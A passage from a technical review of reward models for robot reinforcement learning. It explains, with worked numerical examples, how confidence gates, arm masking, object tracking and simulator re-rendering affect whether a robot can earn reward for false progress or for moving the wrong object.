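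The one-stage code comes from an encoder that learns to reconstruct clips without the instruction. The rest of the reward calculation is the same, so the 27-point difference isolates the effect of the two-stage training. It also suggests that DiTaR's more varied training videos do not explain its whole lead, assuming that the one-stage encoder learned from the same videos. The two-stage code is clearly better for learning, but the test compares policies rather than scores under changed light or cameras, so the advantage may not come from ignoring nuisance changes.

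Li and colleagues also tried using φ itself as the reward instead of its increase. The robots learned several tasks more slowly, including pulling a coffee mug and opening a tap, but learned to turn a dial about as well.

In a test with a real robot arm, Li and colleagues scored 150 demonstrations with each reward model and trained policies on the scored recordings. DiTaR's policies succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 13 for ReWiND, 8 for Diffusion Reward and 5 for VIPER. These policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the robot could not try new behaviour and discover what the model wrongly rewarded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DiTaR still needs a true success reward when a robot learns by trial and error. A camera-based success detector could replace that reward, but would bring back the risk of counting unfinished tasks as complete.

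### Withholding reward when the match is weak

A confidence gate pays no reward, or very little, when the model's evidence is weak. MARVL uses a soft threshold,

r = σ(κ(score − θ)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ sets how steeply it rises. Zhou and colleagues set θ from the scores of the first 10,000 training steps. The robot achieves little in that period, so those scores indicate what the scene earns without progress. The threshold suppresses the small positive scores that would otherwise add up over an execution.

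The gate can also magnify a false score that reaches the threshold. In an invented example where θ is 0.26 and κ is 200, a lamp that raises the similarity between image and instruction from 0.24 to 0.26 raises the reward from 0.02 to 0.50 at every step while it is on. The gate depends only on the score, so the lamp earns the same reward as a successful grasp that raises the score by the same amount.

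Removing the threshold slowed learning in a door-opening task and made the success rate collapse in a button-pressing task. The robot may have learned to collect small false scores, which would explain the collapse, but success rates alone cannot confirm this.

RARM's gate is stricter. Yang and colleagues compare the demonstration with itself and record the highest score for each clip. A clip from the robot's execution counts as a confident match for a demonstration clip only if its score is no more than 0.5 below that clip's recorded score. The robot earns a reward of 1 when a confident match lies further along the demonstration than any earlier one, and 0 otherwise.

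With this rule, the robot cannot earn the same progress twice from a lamp that goes on and off. A false match can still remove later rewards. Suppose the demonstration has 40 clips and the robot has reached the tenth. If an irrelevant change produces a confident match with the thirtieth, the robot earns 1 but then earns nothing for real progress until it passes the thirtieth clip, so it could miss up to 20 rewards. The rule also does not penalize lost progress, so a robot that drops the cube keeps what it has earned.

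Yang and colleagues tested the gate separately in two simulated tasks, with five training runs for each version. Policies did worse without the gate, and also with a gate so strict that progress rarely counted. They also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failure received half as much reward as the success with the gate, but 1.89 times as much without it. Under the same reward rule, four other reward models gave the failure 82 to 97 percent of the reward for the success. On this pair, RARM's matches without the gate were therefore less reliable than the other models' estimates.

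They also used RARM to train a two-armed robot on four real tasks. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training executions.

| Task | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM produced the most successes in every task, while Robometer produced fewer overall than a simple success signal. These trials compared whole reward models, and nobody trained the real robot using RARM without its gate, so how much of the improvement came from the gate is unknown. A person also recorded whether each training attempt had succeeded.

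The gate is most useful when an irrelevant change, such as glare or a blocked camera, makes the scene look unfamiliar. It offers no protection when the change makes the scene look like a later part of the demonstration. For example, a hand in front of an object can look just like a grasp from some angles, so the model could match it to one with high confidence.

RARM also receives no instruction, so it isn't given the name of the object the robot should move. In one simulated task, Yang and colleagues used demonstrations with an object that differed in colour, shape and texture from the one the robot handled. The policy learned about as well as it did with a matching demonstration. Engineers can therefore reuse a demonstration with new objects, but a robot could also earn reward for moving the wrong object in the same way, such as a blue block instead of the red cube in the demonstration.

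## Remedies that score objects instead of images

An object-centric reward uses only the positions or states of particular objects, whereas a network that learns to ignore lighting or camera position still receives the whole image. A program finds the objects that the instruction names, measures how they have changed and discards the rest of the image. In the cube scene, it would locate the red cube and the bowl and reward the robot when the cube gets closer to the bowl. The lamp, the passing colleague and the arm's pose would not count towards the reward, as long as the program keeps finding the right cube.

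Few systems carry out all of these steps. Some remove only the robot from the picture, and others measure every object in the scene, so some irrelevant changes can still earn reward.

### A two-centimetre push

An example shows how much the choice of measurement matters. Suppose a camera looks straight down at a plain table, and each pixel covers 2 by 2 millimetres. A cube 4 centimetres wide fills 400 pixels and has to slide 10 centimetres to the right. The goal picture shows the cube in its final position, with no arm in view. The robot's arm is 10 centimetres wide, reaches 60 centimetres into the picture and covers 15,000 pixels. The whole-image distance is the number of pixels that differ from the goal picture.

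At the start, the arm lies across the table without covering the cube or its goal position. The arm accounts for 15,000 differing pixels, and the cube and its empty goal position account for 400 each, which makes 15,800. The arm then sweeps out of view, nudging the cube 2 centimetres towards its goal. Only the 800 pixels from the cube and its goal position still differ, so the distance has fallen by 95 percent. The whole reduction comes from the arm leaving the view, because the cube does not yet overlap its goal position.

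A point tracker, a network that follows chosen spots on an object from frame to frame, gives a different result. HuDOR, which Guzey and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds its reward from tracked points. If pᵢ is the position of spot i and gᵢ is its goal position, a simple reward for N spots is

r = (1/N) × Σ (‖pᵢ(before) − gᵢ‖ − ‖pᵢ(after) − gᵢ‖).

Every spot on the cube starts 10 centimetres from its goal and ends 8 centimetres away, so the reward is 2 centimetres, or 20 percent of the starting distance, wherever the arm goes. The table gives the share of the starting distance that each event removes. The middle column compares only the pixels outside the arm.

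| Event | Whole image | Arm masked out | Tracked points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm leaves the view and nudges the cube 2 cm | 95% | 0% | 20% |
| Arm leaves the view, cube stays | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Arm moves on top of the cube, cube stays | 2.5% | 50% | 0%, if the tracker keeps the last position |

Masking the arm stops the robot from earning reward by withdrawing the arm, but the small push still earns nothing. Masking also increases the reward for hiding the cube. When the arm covers the cube, 400 of the 800 remaining pixel differences disappear, and an arm that covered both the cube and its goal position would remove them all. A learned embedding would give different numbers than a pixel count, but masking would still delete whatever is behind the arm.

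### Removing the robot from the picture

Robot-aware control, an early system of this kind, gets its mask from information that the robot already has. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's pose, the manufacturer supplies its shape, and the position of the camera then determines which pixels the arm covers. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, used the mask for planning. Their system predicts the images that would follow from many possible action sequences and picks the sequence with the lowest cost,

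C = λ‖r − r_goal‖ + ‖o − o_goal‖,

where r is the position of the robot's hand, o is the image outside the mask, and λ sets how much the hand's position matters. With λ at zero, the goal picture can leave out the robot altogether.

In one test, a real robot arm had to push objects to within 5 centimetres of the place shown in a goal picture that did not show the robot. The prediction model had learned from a different type of arm. The robot succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with the masked cost, but never with an ordinary pixel cost and the same prediction model. With the pixel cost, it tended to pull its arm back into its base, because an arm in front of the background made the image less like the goal picture.

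Here a system that optimized a whole-image score did move the arm to improve that score, but it chose its actions by planning on predicted images, not by learning a policy through trial and error. The pixel cost did not always fail so completely. A conventional prediction model that used it and was trained on several types of robot succeeded in 11 of 30 trials, compared with 27 for the robot-aware system trained on the same robots.

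Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the arm dominated the pixel cost when the goal picture did show a robot. As a result, planners often matched the arm's position in the picture and ignored the object. This is the empty reach expected from the two-number example when the goal picture shows the arm above the bowl.

The masked cost could reward an arm for covering a misplaced object, as in the table above, but the planner still did the task in most trials, with 22 successful pushes. The cost also still depends on the rest of the image, so a lamp or a moved distractor changes it.

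Masking can also help a robot explore before anyone gives it a task. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) trained a network on 200 images to find the robot's pixels. Their system removes those pixels, compares each image with the first image of the run, and rewards the robot for how much has changed. It blurs the images before comparing them to suppress shadows and reflections. It also compares features from a pretrained network and ignores changes below a threshold.

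A real robot arm explored two toy kitchens for about 100 to 150 executions per object and then had to reproduce the scenes in goal pictures. The table gives successes out of 10 trials. LEXA is an earlier exploration method that uses the whole image. The full ALAN system adds a reward for changes that its model cannot yet predict.

| Reward during exploration | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
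|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change outside the robot | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Full ALAN system | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Mendonca and colleagues found that LEXA focused on learning to predict the arm, which filled much of the image. Rewarding only change outside the robot directed exploration towards objects. But the reward treats all objects alike, so opening the fridge earns reward whether or not the task calls for it. That suits exploration, but a robot following an instruction needs a reward that also depends on which object moved.

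### Measuring boxes instead of pixels

A bounding box reduces an object to its position and size, discarding its colour and texture. GraphIRL (2022) learned rewards from such boxes and the geometric relations between them. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a graph whose nodes are the objects and whose edges hold the distances between them. It removes the robot's node and its edges.

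A network turns the graph into an embedding. When it combines the objects, it gives double weight to any object that has moved, because movement often marks the objects that matter. An object counts as moved once its centre shifts by more than 0.5 percent of its box's diagonal within 40 frames, and it keeps the double weight until the end of the execution. If z is the embedding of the current scene and z_goal is the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames, the reward is

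r = −‖z − z_goal‖ + bonus.

The bonus is 5 when a classifier is confident that the task is complete, and 0 otherwise.

To test the reward, Protopapa and colleagues scored successful and failed attempts at a simulated task in which a robot puts shoes in a box. The rewards are negative distances, so a good reward should penalize successes less than failures. The table gives the average total penalty for successes divided by the average for failures, so lower is better, and a value above 1 means that failures score better than successes. XIRL, the whole-image method used for comparison, also measures the distance to a goal embedding.

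| Reward | Original scene | Colours changed | Boxes made inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | 0.90 | 1.76 | not tested |
| GraphIRL | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GraphIRL without the robot | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GORDON with the robot | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| GORDON | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Changing the colours of the scene was enough to make XIRL score failures above successes. The rewards based on boxes did not change, and could not have, because the simulator supplied the boxes and object labels regardless of colour. A real robot would need a detector to find an object such as a shoe, and a new colour could make the detector miss it.

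The last column reports a better test, in which Protopapa and colleagues shifted every box in every frame by a random error of about 1 centimetre along each axis and changed its size by about 5 percent. GORDON still separated successes from failures. But these errors were independent from frame to frame, so they tended to average out over an execution. The test does not cover errors that persist, such as a detector confusing two shoes, which may last for many frames in a row. The tests also did not add distractors or hide objects.

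Removing the robot improved GORDON but made GraphIRL worse. The arm's position can contain useful information, such as whether the gripper has reached a shoe, and some designs cannot compensate for losing it.

Simulated robots learned far better with GORDON than with the older rewards. On two short tasks, taking an umbrella out of a stand and putting rubbish in a bin, they succeeded in 92.5 and 98.8 percent of trials, compared with 3.8 and 0 percent with GraphIRL. GORDON depended heavily on its completion bonus. Without the bonus, robots opened the shoe box in 86 percent of trials but placed the first shoe in only 2.5 percent, whereas with it they completed each step in 98.8 percent. The classifier that grants the bonus uses the same embedding as the distance, so a wrong bounding box can corrupt both, much as one progress estimate determines both parts of Robo-Dopamine's automated reward.

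GORDON also receives no instruction. It learns the target arrangement of objects from demonstrations, and it gives double weight to any moving object, including a distractor that the robot knocks aside.

### Tracking changes within an object

An object's position is a poor measure of progress when the task is to mash a banana or spread sauce on bread. *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (Mandikal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents SPARTA, which measures how much of an object's surface the robot has changed. One network outlines the object in the first image. The vision-language model GPT-4o then classifies regions inside the outline as changed or unchanged. A tracker carries these labels into later images, so a wrong label may persist.

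If A is the area of each kind of region, the main part of the reward is

r = [A_changed(after) − A_changed(before)] / A_unchanged(before).

Suppose half of a slice of bread has sauce on it. Covering another tenth of the slice earns a reward of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A labelling error that briefly adds a tenth to the changed area also adds 0.2, but correcting it subtracts 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the unchanged area has shrunk to 0.4. A flickering label therefore slightly lowers the robot's total reward. A lasting error is more harmful, since the robot keeps the reward for false progress and earns nothing when it later covers that region.

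A real robot trained with SPARTA's reward for 1.5 to 3 hours, without demonstrations. The resulting policies changed 42 to 78 percent of the surface, depending on the object. Policies trained with LIV's similarity reward changed only 8 to 17 percent, less than random movements, which changed 13 to 42 percent. Mandikal and colleagues found that the LIV reward fluctuated erratically while the robot spread sauce, whereas SPARTA's total reward rose smoothly with the covered area.

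The object's outline alone would not have been enough. In tests that started with half-mashed food, a controller that used only the outline kept returning to parts already mashed. One that used SPARTA's regions covered the remaining parts three times as efficiently.

Occlusion can raise this reward. If the brush hides half of the bare bread in the "before" picture, the unchanged area falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and covering the same tenth of the slice earns 0.4 instead of 0.2. SPARTA also pays a completion reward when more than 95 percent of the object has changed. If the program calculates that share from the visible surface, a brush that hides the last bare tenth raises it from 90 to 100 percent and triggers the completion reward early.

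Mandikal and colleagues avoid this by lifting the tool before every picture. The policy chooses where to act but cannot leave the tool in front of the camera, so it can no longer control the occlusion. However, the system gets no visual information while the tool is touching the food, and they leave perception during contact as an open problem.

*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a robot for making the target object's mask larger in the image, which removes the need to measure the object's distance. In nine of eleven training runs, the robot learned to pick up the object more than 90 percent of the time. Halving the distance between a camera and an object roughly quadruples the object's area in the image, so the reward grows quickly as the camera approaches. It would also grow if the detector merged the target with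 a neighbouring object.

### Putting the other objects back

The re-rendered reward in CriticHack takes a different route to the same goal. It keeps an ordinary reward model, in this case Robometer, and removes the effects of unnamed objects from the pictures. Luo and colleagues designed it to stop training from making wrong-object failures more common. After each simulated execution, a program does the following:

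1. It restores the stored state of the simulator for each of the eight moments that Robometer scores.
2. It puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it was at the start.
3. It renders the eight pictures again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction.

The robot and the named objects stay where they were. If the robot pulled the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new pictures show the upper drawer in its starting position with the gripper in front of it, so they show no progress on the task.

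On the initial policy's drawer executions, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The average over all executions was 0.27, which implies an average of about 0.20 for the other failures. Pulling the wrong drawer therefore scored about the same as achieving nothing. In the stacking task, stacks of the wrong cube scored 0.01, compared with 0.55 for correct stacks. The check before training predicted no amplification in either task.

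The training runs confirmed both predictions. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 ± 3.7 points, almost the same as with the true reward. The next table gives the percentages after training, averaged over runs. The stacking results are for the arrangement in which robots trained with Robometer had stacked the wrong cube in most executions.

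| Reward | Stacking: success | Stacking: wrong object | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Re-rendered, other objects put back | 82 | 0 | 31 | 16 |
| Re-rendered, nothing put back | 8 | 59 | 28 | 26 |
| No reward if another object moved | not tested | not tested | 5 | 6 |

The third row is a control, because re-rendering alone might have changed the scores, for example through small differences in image quality. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the final state without moving any objects back, wrong-object failures increased in all three stacking runs and the one drawer run. The improvement therefore comes from moving the objects back.

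The last row tests a simpler rule, which keeps Robometer's score only if no unnamed object moved by more than 1 millimetre. The rule made wrong-object failures rarer, but it also nearly eliminated success. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than a millimetre, so the rule withheld the reward from almost all of them. A looser limit might spare more successes, but the right limit would differ between tasks. Putting the objects back avoids having to choose a limit, because it removes harmless nudges from the picture and successes keep their scores.

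The policies also ran on a real robot arm without further training. Wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8 percent of 120 trials, compared with 24.2 percent for policies trained on the original Robometer reward, a difference of 13.3 ± 10.0 points. Success rates were similar, at 18.3 and 17.5 percent. The re-rendered policies' trials came after the others instead of alternating with them, so a gradual change in the equipment could have affected the comparison.

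Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore and redraw every moment of the execution, so a robot that trains directly on a real table cannot use it. A person also has to specify which simulated objects the instruction names, which gives the reward the information that Robometer failed to extract from the words "middle drawer". The robot stays in the picture, so if its arm hides the red cube in the original image, it also hides the cube in the re-rendered one.

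Some tasks require the robot to move an object that the instruction doesn't name, such as a blue block that fills the bowl where the red cube must go. Once the cube is in the bowl, putting the block back in the image would make the two overlap, so Robometer would have to score an impossible scene. The robot would also earn no reward for removing the block alone.

The reward also does not depend on side effects. Across successful and failed executions, the share that pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further rose by 4.7 ± 4.1 points with the re-rendered reward. It rose by 5.0 points with the true completion reward, which also depends only on the middle drawer, and by 15.7 points with the original Robometer reward. An object-centric reward for placing a cube would be just as high if the robot knocked over a glass on the way, so an engineer who wants to prevent this has to add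 a separate penalty.

### Finding the right object and keeping hold of it

Outside a simulator, an object-centric reward is only as good as the detector or tracker that supplies its measurements. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) offers a practical example. The system rewards a real robot for bringing an object into clear view, using the formula

r = 1 − tanh(10 × D/1000)

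as one part of the reward, where D is the distance in pixels between the centre of the detected box and a target point. Before training, the researchers had to discard recordings in which the detector had labelled objects wrongly.

Such a mistake can greatly inflate the reward under this formula. Suppose the right object is 200 pixels from the target point, which earns 0.04. If the detector mistakes another object only 20 pixels from that point for the right one, the reward jumps to 0.80. The calculation doesn't reveal the error because it works equally well for any box. Researchers can filter recordings by hand, but a robot learning by trial and error constantly produces new ones. If covering the right object makes the detector select a better-placed neighbour instead, the robot can learn to cover the right object.

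Locating objects accurately is a separate problem from choosing the one the instruction refers to. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a success judge can reject a wrong object only if it has learned from such failures or connects the instruction to particular objects. A detector that accepts text descriptions may accurately locate all three drawers in a cabinet but pick the upper one when asked for the middle one, so the reward would measure progress on the wrong drawer.

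Trackers can also introduce errors, such as when a tracked spot slips from the cube onto the gripper as the two touch. If one of ten spots slips and the gripper then moves 10 centimetres towards the goal, the spots' average distance to the goal falls by 1 centimetre although the cube has not moved. Using the median instead of the average would remove this error, as long as most of the spots stay on the cube.

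Hidden spots can also distort the average. If a cube only has to slide, all of its spots are equally far from their goals, so hiding some of them doesn't change the average. If a book has to slide and turn, the spots at one end may be 14 centimetres from their goals and those at the other end 10, for an average of 12 if each end has the same number of spots. When the arm hides the 14-centimetre end and the program averages only the visible spots, the average drops to 10, and the robot gets as much reward as it would for a real push of 2 centimetres. Keeping each hidden spot at its last position prevents this, but causes the same delays as a reward model that abstains.

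A moved camera can also distort a reward based on object positions. If the goal is a fixed place in the image, bumping the tripod shifts every tracked point towards or away from it. Measuring the cube's position relative to the bowl largely solves this, since both shift together. If the program tracks positions in three dimensions, it can instead convert them to the robot's coordinates, but this requires an accurate record of where the camera is.

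In some tasks, the program has no suitable object to measure. In one RRM-Bench-1K recording, a robot makes the motions of watering a plant without watering it. The can moves much as it should, so a reward based on its position would count the attempt as a success. The program would have to detect the water or the wet soil. Cloth is difficult for another reason. Folding a shirt neatly in half hides the visible side inside the fold, so a tracker loses its points when the robot does the task correctly.
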